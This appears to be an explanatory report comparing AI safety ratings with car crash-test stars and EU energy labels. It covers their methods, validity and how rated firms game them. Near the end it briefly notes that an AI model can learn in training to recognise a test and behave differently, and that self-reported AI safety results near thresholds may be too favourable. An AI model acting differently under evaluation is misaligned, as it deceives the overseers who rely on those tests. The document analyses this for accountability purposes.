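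Common Sense Media (2026) rated Google's AI search features Unacceptable in July, after more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. The features missed clear signs of suicidal thoughts and sometimes recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had closed in 2023. They also completed all 180 homework assignments testers entered. Common Sense Media stressed that families and schools can't turn the features off.

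Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Claude Moderate in March. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, and few teenagers report using it directly, so its better rating may partly reflect lower exposure. The Institute has also expanded its testing over the past year, so ratings from different months are hard to compare.

There is less evidence that the ratings change products. OpenAI updated a help page to mention the three-hour wait for alerts, which is useful to parents but doesn't speed up the alerts. When Common Sense Media rated Google's Gemini chatbot High Risk for children and teenagers in September 2025, Google accepted that some answers had fallen short and said it had added protections. It also suspected that the testers had used features unavailable to younger users.

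### Funding from the companies it rates

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, funds the Institute along with Anthropic, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and several wealthy investors. Common Sense Media named these funders when it launched the Institute but didn't say how much each gives. The Institute says it alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations. Companies see the findings before publication and can correct facts, but they can't approve or edit the report. The Institute's board of advisers excludes current employees and affiliates of funders and partners. Former employees of rated companies can join, and one adviser, John Giannandrea, used to run search and AI at Google.

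The ratings so far give little sign of favouritism. The Institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating five months after naming the OpenAI Foundation as a funder, and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product. It rated Claude Moderate six weeks before Anthropic appeared on the list of funders, which was worse than the Minimal that Common Sense Media had given Claude in 2025. Outsiders would find it much harder to see whether funders influenced which products the Institute tests first or which harms it adds to its Red Lines. Publishing the planned order of tests in advance would help.

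### Products that change during the test

ChatGPT changed while the Youth AI Safety Institute was testing it. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August 2026 but didn't launch them until 10 September, in the middle of the second round of tests. The underlying model may have changed too, and the Institute acknowledges that it can't separate such changes from the effects of the teen settings. The fall in hotline referrals is therefore good evidence of what ChatGPT did in September but weak evidence that the new settings caused it. The Institute also didn't measure how often its testers agreed with one another, so it's hard to tell how much of a small change, such as the fall from 77% to 74%, might be noise.

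Nearly three months passed between the first prompt and the published rating. Duffy points out that AI models often gain new abilities every week or month, while a physical product may change little once it is on sale. A parent who reads the ChatGPT rating a few months later may be reading about an outdated version of the product.

ChatGPT's rating also got worse for a reason unrelated to the product. Common Sense Media rated it High in October 2025 and separately rated its use for mental-health support Unacceptable a month later. The 2026 assessment merged the two ratings into a single Unacceptable. The Institute cautions that the assessments don't directly measure how the product changed.

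The Youth AI Safety Institute plans to build automated versions of its human tests to run alongside its testers. The technical groups Transluce and Humane Intelligence are helping, according to the Institute's *AI products need a key benchmark*. Automated tests would be cheap enough to repeat after every major update. But software would have to judge whether an answer to a suicidal teenager was good enough, and its mistakes would affect the ratings just as the evaluator's mistakes affect AILuminate. The psychiatrists who now review the answers would still have to check a sample of its judgments.

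## Crash-test stars for cars

Crash-test stars are probably the best-known safety rating, and the Youth AI Safety Institute modelled its testing on them. A rater crashes a new car with dummies inside, estimates how badly the crash would have injured people, and publishes the result. The US government has rated new cars this way since the 1979 model year and has used stars since 1994. Euro NCAP, backed by several governments and by motoring, consumer and insurance groups, has rated cars sold in Europe since 1997. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American insurers, runs its own tests and rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

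Researchers have checked all three against real crashes, so there is much better evidence on their validity (how closely a better rating goes with less harm) than for any AI rating.

### How a US star is made

In the US, the government's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rates cars. It buys them from dealers and pays laboratories to crash them. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) describes the current method, which took effect with the 2011 model year.

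| Test | What happens | Dummies |
|---|---|---|
| Front | The car hits a rigid wall at 35 mph | Average-sized man driving, small woman beside him |
| Side, barrier | A moving barrier hits the car at 38.5 mph | Average-sized man driving, small woman in the back |
| Side, pole | The car slides into a narrow pole at 20 mph | Small woman driving |
| Rollover | A driver swerves the car sharply, and the rater measures its width and centre of gravity | None |

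Sensors in the dummies record forces, accelerations and chest compression. An injury-risk curve then converts each reading into a probability of serious injury. Researchers derived these curves mostly from tests on human bodies. For an average-sized man's thigh, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(5.7949 − 0.5196F)), where F is the force in kilonewtons. A force of 3 kilonewtons gives a risk of 1.4%, and 10 kilonewtons gives 35%.

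The agency treats injuries to different parts of the body as independent, so the chance of at least one serious injury is:

P = 1 − (1 − P_head) × (1 − P_neck) × (1 − P_chest) × (1 − P_thigh)

Suppose a car's driver dummy has a head injury score of 250, a neck score of 0.3, 25 mm of chest compression and 3 kilonewtons on the thigh. The curves give risks of 0.5%, 6.7%, 2.6% and 1.4%, which combine to 10.8%. If the passenger's risk is 14.2%, the average for the front test is 12.5%. NHTSA divides this by a fixed baseline of 15% to get a relative risk of 0.83.

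For the side tests, the driver's risk is 80% of the barrier result plus 20% of the pole result. With risks of 5% and 15%, that makes 7%. If the rear passenger's risk is 8%, the side average is 7.5% and the relative risk is 0.50. Finally, suppose the car has a 12.4% chance of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash, which is again a relative risk of 0.83. The overall score is a weighted average:

Overall = 5/12 × front + 4/12 × side + 3/12 × rollover = 5/12 × 0.83 + 4/12 × 0.50 + 3/12 × 0.83 = 0.72

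The agency publishes stars for each type of crash as well as overall, using these cut-offs:

| Stars | Relative risk (front, side and overall) | Equivalent risk of serious injury | Chance of rollover (rollover stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Below 0.67 | Below 10% | Below 10% |
| 4 | 0.67 to below 1.00 | 10% to below 15% | 10% to below 20% |
| 3 | 1.00 to below 1.33 | 15% to below 20% | 20% to below 30% |
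| 2 | 1.33 to below 2.67 | 20% to below 40% | 30% to below 40% |
| 1 | 2.67 or more | 40% or more | 40% or more |

The invented car gets four stars overall, with five for side crashes and four each for the other two.

The baseline is the average driver's risk in frontal tests of 2008 models, so a typical 2008 car would be on the line between three and four stars. NHTSA has kept this baseline fixed so that buyers can compare cars from different years, whereas AILuminate's reference changes whenever small AI models improve. The legal safety minimum for cars is far below the average. NHTSA calculated that a car passing the compulsory frontal test with 20% to spare would have an injury risk of 52%, well within the one-star range.

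The weights reflect each crash type's share of injuries to belted occupants. AI raters usually have weaker reasons for their weights. The AI Safety Index and SaferAI both weight their domains equally, and neither has a count of harms to justify doing so.

The method still averages the results, so it can hide a weakness. A car with relative risks of 1.00 in front crashes, 0.30 in side crashes and 0.55 for rollover scores 0.65 overall. It earns five stars despite having only three for frontal crashes, which carry the most weight. Several groups warned the agency about this, which is one reason it also publishes the separate stars.

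NHTSA releases a ratings calculator each year that includes the dummies' readings, so anyone can check the arithmetic. The agency is also careful enough about details to have issued a formal correction, *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2014), solely to clarify how it rounds a number that ends in 5.

Some commenters on the 2008 revision wanted carmakers to run the tests themselves under NHTSA's supervision. NHTSA refused because it thought a carmaker could run several tests and report only the best, and would know which car the laboratory was about to crash. It also lacked the staff to inspect carmakers' laboratories.

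### Euro NCAP and its 2026 revision

Euro NCAP relies on the weakest-link rule much more than NHTSA does. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) scores a car out of 100 in each of four stages. Safe Driving covers technology that keeps the driver attentive and within the speed limit, and Crash Avoidance covers systems such as automatic braking. Crash Protection includes the traditional crash tests, and Post-Crash Safety covers how quickly rescuers can get people out. A car must reach a minimum score in every stage to earn a given number of stars, a rule Euro NCAP calls the "worst score principle".

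| Stage | Minimum for five stars in 2026 | In 2027 | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Crash Avoidance | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Crash Protection | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Post-Crash Safety | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The minimum drops by ten points for each star fewer. Euro NCAP can move up to five of a car's surplus points to a neighbouring stage, which makes the rating less sensitive to tiny differences. If a crash test shows a red result, the worst colour, for any part of an occupant's body, the car can't get more than four stars. Euro NCAP also calculates a weighted average, in which Crash Protection counts for half, but uses it only to choose the best cars of the year.

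The Škoda Peaq, an electric SUV, scored 94% for protecting its occupants, the highest result so far under the new rules (Hesse, 2026, *Euro NCAP 2026*). It scored only 65% for Safe Driving but still got five stars under the temporary minimums (*Deset novih automobila na EuroNCAP testu*, 2026). Under the permanent minimums, the same scores would earn it four stars at most.

The Cupra Raval, a small electric car, scored 91% in Crash Protection but got only four stars because some of its driver-assistance equipment wasn't standard. *Three Chinese EVs score five stars in latest Euro NCAP test* (Burnett, 2026) notes that an optional safety pack raises the rating to five. A buyer who took the four stars to mean a weaker body would be wrong, and would need the stage scores to see the mistake.

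Euro NCAP (2025) called the revision its largest since it introduced overall ratings in 2009, and plans to update the tests every three years. The new rules cover a wider range of body sizes, reward physical buttons for common controls, and require powered door handles to work after a crash. Euro NCAP now also drives the cars on ordinary roads, because owners had complained about annoying warnings, which can lead drivers to switch off safety systems.

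Frequent changes to the tests make star ratings harder to compare over time. A car's rating normally stays valid for six or seven years, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*, so two five-star cars in the same showroom may have passed quite different tests.

### Stars and deaths on the road

Crash ratings are hard to check against road deaths because deaths depend on drivers as well as cars. Fast cars that appeal to young men are in many fatal crashes, even if they protect their occupants well. One early comparison of US test scores with death rates found no substantial relationship, even in data narrowed by seat-belt use, crash direction and car size.

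Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, avoided the problem. Congress had told NHTSA, where Kahane worked, to find out whether its tests predicted real injuries. He studied only head-on collisions between two cars in which both drivers wore seat belts and at least one of them died. Both cars are in the same crash, so how safely each driver drove beforehand hardly matters. He found 396 such collisions in which the agency had tested both models or near-identical ones.

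He used the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes to predict how many drivers would die in each group, then compared this with the actual deaths. In 125 collisions, one car's dummy had recorded a chest acceleration above 56 g in the test and the other car's had not. In the cars with the worse result, 80 drivers died against an expected 68.2. In the others, 74 died against an expected 77.6. Comparing the ratios of actual to expected deaths gives a 19% lower risk of death in the cars that did better.

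A combined score for head, chest and thighs gave a larger difference, 26%. Kahane weighted the three body regions to best fit these same collisions, so the 26% is probably a little too high. Simpler ways of dividing the cars still gave reductions of 14% to 22%, and his overall estimate was 20% to 25% for cars of equal weight. He warned that this was an average, and that a particular model with a poor score might not be more dangerous than one with a good score.

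The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, was more skeptical of the ratings. GAO's *Highway Safety* (1995) divided cars into five equal groups by test result and compared their death rates in frontal crashes. The worst group had a clearly higher rate, but the other four did not differ significantly from one another. GAO also compared the highway safety agency's results with carmakers' own versions of the same test. The two tests gave the same number of stars only about half the time and differed by two or more stars in 8% of cases. The highway safety agency usually crashes just one car of each model, so a one-star difference may be due to chance.

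The two studies are compatible, since both suggest that the tests could identify dangerous cars but were poor at ranking the decent ones. However, they concern frontal tests from before the mid-1990s, so they don't validate the formula NHTSA uses now.

The evidence on Euro NCAP is more recent and covers far more crashes. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, a 2002 study of collisions between cars, found that models with three or four stars were about 30% safer than models with two stars or no rating for severe and fatal injuries, but not for minor ones. *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings* (Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2005) estimated that the risk of a severe or fatal injury fell by 12% with each additional star.

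In 2010 the same three researchers compared two-star and five-star cars. Like Kahane, they used two-car crashes, which controls for speed, and they corrected for weight. Occupants of five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury and a 23% lower risk of a serious or fatal one. Their risk of death was 68% lower, but with a margin of error of 32 points either way, since few of the crashes were fatal. Five-star cars also tended to be newer designs, so some of the gap may come from improvements that the tests didn't measure.

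The 2019 paper *Developments in car crash safety* analysed 202,360 two-car crashes reported by Swedish police and 57,863 injuries recorded by emergency departments. Euro NCAP star ratings matched real injuries at every level of severity. The study also found a 58% lower risk of serious or fatal injury in cars launched in 2015–2018 than in cars launched in 1980–1984. Euro NCAP doesn't account for all of that reduction, because laws, rescue services and ordinary engineering also improved.

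*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found a clear trend towards fewer driver deaths in vehicles with better IIHS ratings, though not in every group of vehicles. Vehicles rated good generally had lower death rates than those rated poor. As with the American stars, the middle ratings were less reliable, and vehicles rated acceptable or marginal didn't always fall in between.

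### What the stars leave out

The ratings' biggest omission is vehicle weight. The frontal test crashes a car into a rigid wall, which is like hitting an identical car head-on, so it can't show what happens when a small car hits a large one. NHTSA therefore warns that buyers can't compare frontal or overall stars between weight classes, although they can compare side and rollover results. If a five-star small car and a four-star pickup collide, the car may protect its driver less well.

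Weight is a large factor in head-on crash deaths. Kahane considered head-on crashes between 3,000-pound cars driven by belted 20-year-old men and 2,500-pound cars driven by belted 50-year-old women. His formulas predicted nearly 11 times as many deaths among the women, although part of the gap comes from the drivers' differences in age and sex.

A heavy car also protects its own occupants partly by putting other people at greater risk, and a rating that measured only occupant safety would reward it for that. Euro NCAP partly corrects for this in the frontal test it introduced in 2020, which examines damage to the barrier as well as to the car and takes points from large vehicles that are too stiff (What Car?'s *Euro NCAP makes biggest changes to crash tests in a decade* quotes a board member on the reasons).

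American stars also give no credit for avoiding a crash. Driver-assistance features get a separate tick on the agency's website (Sidley, *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*). The rollover stars measure how easily a car tips over, not how well its roof and seat belts protect people when it does. In 2008 the agency turned down proposals to rate protection for pedestrians and children, usually because it lacked data or a reliable test. Claybrook (2008), in *Revamped Vehicle Rating Program Still Has Glaring Omissions*, welcomed the new pole test and the female dummies but thought the changes didn't go far enough.

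The agency doesn't always make these limits clear to buyers. One of its flyers, posted on the website of NADA, the American car dealers' association, is headed "More Stars = Safer Cars". The statement that the agency can't test every kind of crash appears further down.

### How carmakers responded

Carmakers mostly responded by building safer cars, until nearly all of them scored well. Fewer than 30% of the 1979 models that NHTSA tested would have earned four or five stars for the driver's seat, but 98% of the 2007 models did. GAO thought the tests had contributed to the improvement but couldn't say how much. By 2008 consumer groups were complaining that most vehicles got four or five stars, which made it hard to choose between them (6abc's *Government to improve crash test program* (2008)). NHTSA responded with that year's revision, which added new dummies, a pole test and stricter cut-offs.

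Ratings have also crowded near the top in Europe. In 2019, 75% of the 55 cars that Euro NCAP tested got five stars, according to slides on the website of Trafikverket, the Swedish transport agency. Even under the tougher 2026 rules, nine of the ten cars in November's results got five stars, and the Nissan Leaf got four. The temporary minimums and carmakers' advance notice of the new rules help to explain these high ratings.

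Making a safety test harder takes time, and the companies being rated can delay the change. NHTSA decided in its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) to add pedestrian protection to its ratings, mostly by copying Euro NCAP's method. It had planned to start with 2026 models, but in September 2025 it postponed the change by a year. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reported that a group representing nearly all the major carmakers had complained that the agency hadn't published its test procedures. The complaint was fair, but the delay also gave the carmakers another year without the new test.

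In 2012 the IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, in which the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. This imitates clipping a tree or the corner of another car. Most of the main crash structure is closer to the center, so many cars that did well in other tests did badly in this one. Carmakers redesigned their cars, and the ratings soon improved.

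In 2016, to see whether passengers had benefited too, the IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had all earned a good rating on the driver's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating, and the Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor. Some makers had evidently strengthened mainly the side that the IIHS tested. This was legal, unlike the software some carmakers used to cheat on emissions tests, and it made drivers safer. But a buyer who saw a "good" rating would naturally have assumed that it applied to both front seats. Because the IIHS chose its own tests and could buy cars to check its suspicion, it was able to begin rating the passenger side in 2017.

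Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, cheated on safety tests. In April 2023 it admitted that it had modified the inner door trim on cars used in side-impact tests to make the trim less likely to break with a sharp edge. The cars it sold didn't have the modification. About 88,000 cars were affected, most of them Toyotas. In December an independent committee reported 174 more irregularities, across 25 kinds of test and 64 models, the oldest from 1989. In some crash tests, a timer rather than the car's sensors had set off the airbags. Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models.

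These tests were for type approval, the government's permission to sell a model, not for star ratings, so the scandal isn't evidence that Daihatsu's stars were false. It does support NHTSA's refusal to let carmakers test their own cars for stars, because Daihatsu had prepared the cars and reported the results itself. The committee blamed tight development schedules. A rater who buys an ordinary car from a dealer doesn't have to trust the maker to supply an unmodified one.

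### What crash-test raters have that AI raters lack

Crash-test raters run the tests themselves or choose the laboratory that does, whereas the AI Safety Index and SaferAI rely mostly on companies' own documents. Some AI raters do run tests, but an AI product may change after testing, while a car on the road keeps most of the structure that was tested.

The harm in a car crash is also well defined. Researchers have measured how the force on a crash-test dummy relates to broken bones, and doctors grade the injuries on a standard scale. AI raters have no comparable measurements linking their scores to injuries or other harm. The Youth AI Safety Institute can count how often a chatbot fails to point a teenager in crisis to help, but nobody knows how many more teenagers come to harm as a result. A letter grade for existential safety is even further from any measured harm.

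Finally, accident records can prove a crash rating wrong. The US keeps a file on every fatal crash, including the car models involved and whether the drivers wore seat belts. Kahane could have found no difference between good and bad performers, as the earlier comparison had, and the agency would have had to explain why its stars were worth publishing. No similar file exists for AI. The AI Safety Index lists incidents but not how much each developer's models are used, so readers can't compare incident rates.

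Raters could fix part of this for everyday harms, such as bad advice to people in crisis, if companies shared figures on usage and outcomes. Even then it might take a while. The American crash tests began with 1979 models, and Kahane's study didn't come out until 1994. Accident records can't help with catastrophes, since waiting for them to build up would defeat the purpose of the rating.

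## Energy labels for appliances

The European Union's energy label shows buyers how efficiently a product uses electricity, on a coloured scale from a dark green A to a red G. Shops must display it beside fridges, washing machines, televisions and many other products. Fridges have carried the label since 1995.

The EU lets appliance manufacturers test their own products, calculate the energy class and print the label, and national authorities check a sample afterwards. NHTSA, by contrast, refused to let carmakers test their own cars for its star ratings.

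### How a fridge gets its class

The manufacturer runs the fridge in a room at 16 °C, runs it again at 32 °C, and averages the two readings of daily electricity use. It multiplies the average by 365 to get the annual consumption, then divides this by a reference consumption that depends on the fridge's size and type. The result, as a percentage, is the energy efficiency index, and a lower index is better.

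The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2016* (2019) gives the rules for the reference. In the corrected version of the formula, it is:

Reference = C × D × the sum, over all compartments, of A × B × (Vc / V) × (N + V × r × M)

Vc is the compartment's volume in litres and V is the total volume. N and M are constants for each type of compartment, and r is higher for colder compartments (1.00 for fresh food, 2.10 for a freezer). The other four factors are allowances. A adds up to 10% for automatic defrosting, B up to 5% for built-in models, C between 15% and 56% for combining compartments such as a fridge and a freezer, and D up to 5% for extra doors or compartments.

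For a freestanding fridge with a single fresh-food compartment, all the allowances are 1, so the formula simplifies to 75 + 0.12 × litres, in kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. The reference consumption is 93 kWh for a 150-litre fridge and 123 kWh for a 400-litre fridge.

| Class | Index | Most a 150-litre fridge can use (kWh a year) | Most a 400-litre fridge can use (kWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 41 | 38 | 50 |
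| B | Over 41, up to 51 | 47 | 63 |
| C | Over 51, up to 64 | 60 | 79 |
| D | Over 64, up to 80 | 74 | 98 |
| E | Over 80, up to 100 | 93 | 123 |
| F | Over 100, up to 125 | 116 | 154 |
| G | Over 125 | No limit | No limit |

Suppose the small fridge uses 0.14 kWh a day in the cool room and 0.30 in the warm one. The average is 0.22, or about 80 kWh a year, which gives an index of 86 and a class of E. The large one uses 0.16 and 0.36, or about 95 kWh a year, which gives an index of 77 and a class of D. The large fridge uses 15 kWh more a year but gets the better class because its reference is 30 kWh higher.

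Grading fridges relative to their size makes sense for a family that needs 400 litres and wants the most efficient fridge of that size. It is misleading for someone living alone who picks a large D-rated fridge over a small E-rated one to save electricity. The label also prints the annual consumption in kWh, which would correct the mistake, but the number is less eye-catching than a coloured arrow. Buyers can't see the allowances for features such as automatic defrosting, so two freezers of the same size that use the same amount of electricity can be in different classes because one of them defrosts itself.

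Each cut-off is about 25% higher than the one before, so a fridge has to use roughly a fifth less electricity to move up a class. In the first published version, class B began at an index of 42, so a fridge with an index of 41.5 had no class. The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2016* (2020) closed the gap.

### Declare first, check later

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017), a manufacturer can sell a fridge without anyone approving its energy class first, but it must register each new model in a database. Anyone can look up the class and the main figures in the public part of the database. Only the authorities and the Commission can see the other part, which contains the measurements, calculations and test conditions. The manufacturer must keep that information there for 15 years after selling the last unit of that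 model.

An authority that checks a model compares the label with the file and then tests one unit. The unit passes if its annual consumption is no more than 10% above the declared figure. If it fails, the authority tests three more. If their average is also more than 10% too high, the model fails, along with any identical models sold under other names. The authority can then order the manufacturer to correct the label or withdraw the product, and can charge it for the tests.

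The 10% margin exists because laboratories get slightly different results from the same fridge. Manufacturers aren't allowed to use it when they fill in the label, but it is hard to stop them. A 400-litre fridge that actually uses 107 kWh a year is an E. If its maker declares 98 kWh, it becomes a D, and an accurate check will find consumption only 9% above the declared figure. The label will therefore pass unless the manufacturer's own file contains the true measurement.

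If a product such as a fridge can detect test conditions and change its behaviour to get a better result, the law requires the authority to fail the model, whatever its measurements. Manufacturers also need the owner's consent for any software update that would worsen a figure on the label.

It is harder to say how well the checks work. Il Tempo's *Tests of fridges show positive results* (2026) reported on EU fridge tests and quoted a Commission official who said the good results confirmed that regular checks are effective. But those manufacturers might have been honest without the checks. Manufacturers were still advised to make sure their labels were accurate.

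### From A to A+++ and back again

The first labels ran from A to G. Fridges improved, partly because of the label, until so many reached A that the letter was of little use. The EU then added new classes above A instead of raising the standard for an A, which would have moved existing products down.

| Period | Scale on fridge labels | What a buyer found in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | A to G | Products spread over the scale at first, then crowding towards the top |
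| 2004–2011 | A++ to G | Two new classes above A |
| 2011–2021 | A+++ to D | From mid-decade, only A+, A++ and A+++, all of them green |
| Since March 2021 | A to G | Class A empty at the start, former A+++ models mostly in B to F |

By the middle of the 2010s, minimum standards had removed every new fridge rated below A+ from the market, which left four of the label's seven classes empty. The least efficient fridge a shop could sell therefore had a green label and what looked like a top mark.

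Researchers had warned about this beforehand. In 2009 the Commission proposed classes such as "A-20%", for a product that used 20% less than an A. In an experiment, half the participants chose between products with the old label and half between the same products with the proposed one. idw's *New EU energy label critical for emissions' targets* (2009) reported that the label's importance in their choices was 34% with the old label and 24% with the proposed one. The Commission dropped the idea, and the EU settled on plus signs instead. *Revising EU energy label* describes this as a last-minute decision that satisfied neither consumer groups nor industry.

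Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012), in *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco‐labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice*, tested how the plus signs affected German consumers' choices. Two groups, of 90 and 97 people, chose between televisions that differed in brand, price, technology and energy class, with each person making 12 choices. One group saw the A to G label and the other saw A+++ to D. According to ZEW's *New European Union Energy Label Slows Down Sales of Energy-Saving Appliances*, the first group would pay €133 more for an A than for a B, while the second would pay only €49 more for an A+++ than for an A++. The second group also gave less weight to energy class and more to price.

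The groups were small, and the plus signs were new to people who had known A to G for over a decade. Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021) largely avoided both problems in *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*. In 2018, when both scales were familiar, they asked 1,099 Germans to imagine that their fridge had broken down and to choose between two new ones, six times. A third saw fridges labelled A+, A++ and A+++, a third saw the equivalent fridges labelled G, E and B, and a third saw both labels.

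| Label shown | Extra people would pay for the best class over the worst | Expected share choosing the best class |
|---|---|---|
| A+++ to D | €331 | 37% |
| A to G | €564 | 53% |
| Both | €331 | 37% |

The new scale raised the value of the best class by €233 but did not change the value of the middle class, which was worth about €116 more than the worst under either label. Showing both labels cancelled the benefit, which is a good argument for a quick changeover. The actual changeover gave most shops 14 working days.

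Sums like €564 are probably too high, since nobody in the experiment had to pay. Faure and colleagues also matched A+++ to B and A+ to G, the widest gap the new scale was likely to produce. In shops, many former A+++ fridges became a C, a D or worse, so the gap was often narrower.

Sales data suggest a much smaller effect. Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven (2025), in *How Effective are Energy Labels?*, studied fridge sales in Belgium, France, Germany and Poland from 2019 to 2022. After the labels changed, the average fridge sold used 3.3% to 4.2% less electricity, allowing for size and other features, but they could not attribute the fall to the new label. They then used a model of buyers' behaviour to simulate the effect of putting the new labels on the fridges on sale in February 2021, the last month of the old ones. In the simulation, average consumption fell by 2.2% in Germany and 0.7%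 in France. Banning the two worst classes instead would have cut it by 9.6% to 15.5%, but raised fridge prices by 6.4% to 9.4%.

The simulation leaves out whatever manufacturers did to earn a better letter, which may be the label's larger effect. That effect is hard to isolate. Schleich, Durand and Brugger, in *How effective are EU MEPS and energy labels for cold appliances*, estimated that the rules of 2010 and 2011 raised the market share of fridges rated A+ or better by 15 to 38 percentage points in eight countries, but those rules combined the new label with tougher minimum standards.

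EU law now requires the Commission to review a label for rescaling when it estimates that 30% of the units sold are in class A, or 50% in A and B together, and expects the technology to keep improving. Class A must be empty when a label is rescaled, and the Commission must expect most models to take at least ten years to reach it. NHTSA's star ratings have no such trigger, and AILuminate's reference can change at any time.

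### Bunching at the cut-offs

Many buyers care about the letter itself. In an experiment with about 5,000 German households, Andor, Gerster and Sommer found that most valued a better class by more than the electricity it would save (*Consumer Inattention, Heuristic Thinking and the Role of Energy Labels*, 2020). A manufacturer therefore gains a lot from getting a fridge just past a cut-off and very little from improving it further, so products bunch just on the better side of the line.

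Energy Star, an American certification for efficient products, has a single cut-off. For fridges, the government sets it as a percentage below the legal maximum for electricity use. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) tracked fridge models on the American market as the government raised that percentage from 10% to 15% in 2004 and to 20% in 2008. In each period, most fridges only just met either the legal maximum or the Energy Star requirement. When the Energy Star requirement tightened, the second group's electricity use fell to match, often in the year before the change took effect. Few models used much less electricity than Energy Star required.

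Certified fridges sell for 1% to 6% more, which helps to explain why manufacturers wanted to qualify but not why they only just met the requirement. Houde suggests that buyers who look only for the star give manufacturers no reason to exceed it. Manufacturers may also hold back improvements so that the government doesn't tighten the requirement.

Bunching isn't cheating in itself, because a fridge redesigned to use 20% less than the maximum saves its owner electricity, and the group that moved in the American data looks like real progress. But Houde used consumption figures reported by manufacturers, which can't show whether the fridges performed as well in other laboratories. Until 2010 a manufacturer could get the certificate by sending in a list of models. The government began requiring independent tests of some models after GAO found the scheme too lenient.

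*Cold case* (Goeschl 2019) compared the energy efficiency index that manufacturers declared with the index a third party measured for 212 fridges and freezers sold in Europe before and after the EU label arrived. Under the label, the declared figures bunched at the class cut-offs, but the measured ones did not. The declared figures understated the average model's energy use by at least 13%, with the understatement concentrated around the cut-offs. Goeschl attributed well over half of the discrepancy to systematic causes rather than to error. Before the label, there was no bunching and much less understatement.

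Understating a new model's energy use can make an improvement look larger than it is. Suppose a manufacturer correctly declares that its old model uses 100 kWh a year and declares 80 kWh for the new one, enough to move up a class today. If the new model's true figure is 13% higher than declared, it uses about 90 kWh, and only about half of the advertised saving is real. This example doesn't represent the whole market, where some manufacturers will have reported accurately and others will have understated energy use by more. The EU has tightened its rules since the years Goeschl studied, and the database now makes false figures easier to find.

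### The empty vacuum cleaner

In Goeschl's data, the test was sound but some manufacturers reported its results inaccurately, whereas the problem with vacuum cleaners was the test itself. The EU began requiring energy labels for vacuum cleaners in September 2014, and manufacturers had to measure energy performance with an empty bag or dust container (Mina 2018). An empty test can't detect any loss of performance as a bag fills with dust, so Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, argued that the test made its rivals' machines look better than they were.

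Dyson at first lost its challenge to the EU's energy labelling rules for vacuum cleaners. The General Court of the European Union found that the company had failed to show that a more reliable, accurate and reproducible test existed (*Dyson's action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling*, 2015). In 2017 the EU's highest court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. The General Court then annulled the rules because testing an empty cleaner did not reflect "conditions as close as possible to actual conditions of use" (*The General Court annuls the regulation on the energy labelling*, 2018).

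The first judgment was about whether laboratories could repeat the test and get the same result, and the second was about whether the test resembled what people do at home. The empty test was repeatable because it used no dust, which is hard to standardise. The 2018 judgment means that the EU can't give up realism altogether to get repeatable results.

Fridge tests involve a similar compromise. The two test rooms average 24 °C, partly to account for the extra energy a fridge uses to cool warm food. This is cheaper and easier to repeat than having someone load the shelves. No court has found that it favours one kind of fridge over another.

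According to ProductIP's *vacuum cleaners energy labelling annulled effective immediately*, the court annulled all the labelling rules for vacuum cleaners because it could not separate the energy test from the rest. As a result, manufacturers could not label any vacuum cleaner until the EU adopted new rules. Buyers had relied for over four years on labels based on an unrealistic test, and then had no labels. Dyson maintained that the label had cost it sales. When a later ruling went against the company in 2021, it said it would appeal.

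### Safety tests that nobody can repeat

Like fridge makers, AI developers test their own products and publish the results, which appear in system cards. Their safety frameworks also set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and a developer whose model falls just below one avoids having to add expensive protections. The fridge data give some reason to expect that results near such a threshold will be too favourable, even if nobody intends to deceive.

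A fridge maker must use a test and cut-offs that the EU chose, while an AI developer generally chooses its own tests and thresholds and can revise both. Goeschl could find bunching because he had 212 products rated on the same index. There are only a few dozen leading AI models, and they have no common index, so a researcher could not tell a suspicious cluster from a coincidence.

The more important difference is that an authority can buy the fridge and run the test again. It needs a laboratory, a published method and the price of up to four fridges, but not the manufacturer's cooperation. Repeating Anthropic's sessions with biology and chemistry experts would require similar experts, the same questions and probably a version of the model that the company doesn't sell. The Future of Life Institute can't do this, so it has to take such results on trust.

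Regulators could copy one part of the EU's system without waiting for a standard test. They could require AI developers to file their raw results, test conditions and calculations in a closed database, as fridge makers do. An authority could then at least check whether a system card matches the company's own measurements, and a developer that changed its model would have to file again. The ban on products designed to recognise a test and behave differently would be harder to copy, because an AI model can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it.

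## What a simple grade gives its readers

Raters usually measure more than they publish. The Future of Life Institute works out a decimal score for each domain of its AI Safety Index but prints only a letter, and the European fridge label turns a measured energy index into one of seven classes. The more familiar argument for leaving out this detail is that people act on a simple grade and ignore a long report. Economists have also shown that a coarse grade can sometimes inform the public better than an exact score, because more firms agree to take part.

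### Why a coarse grade can be more informative

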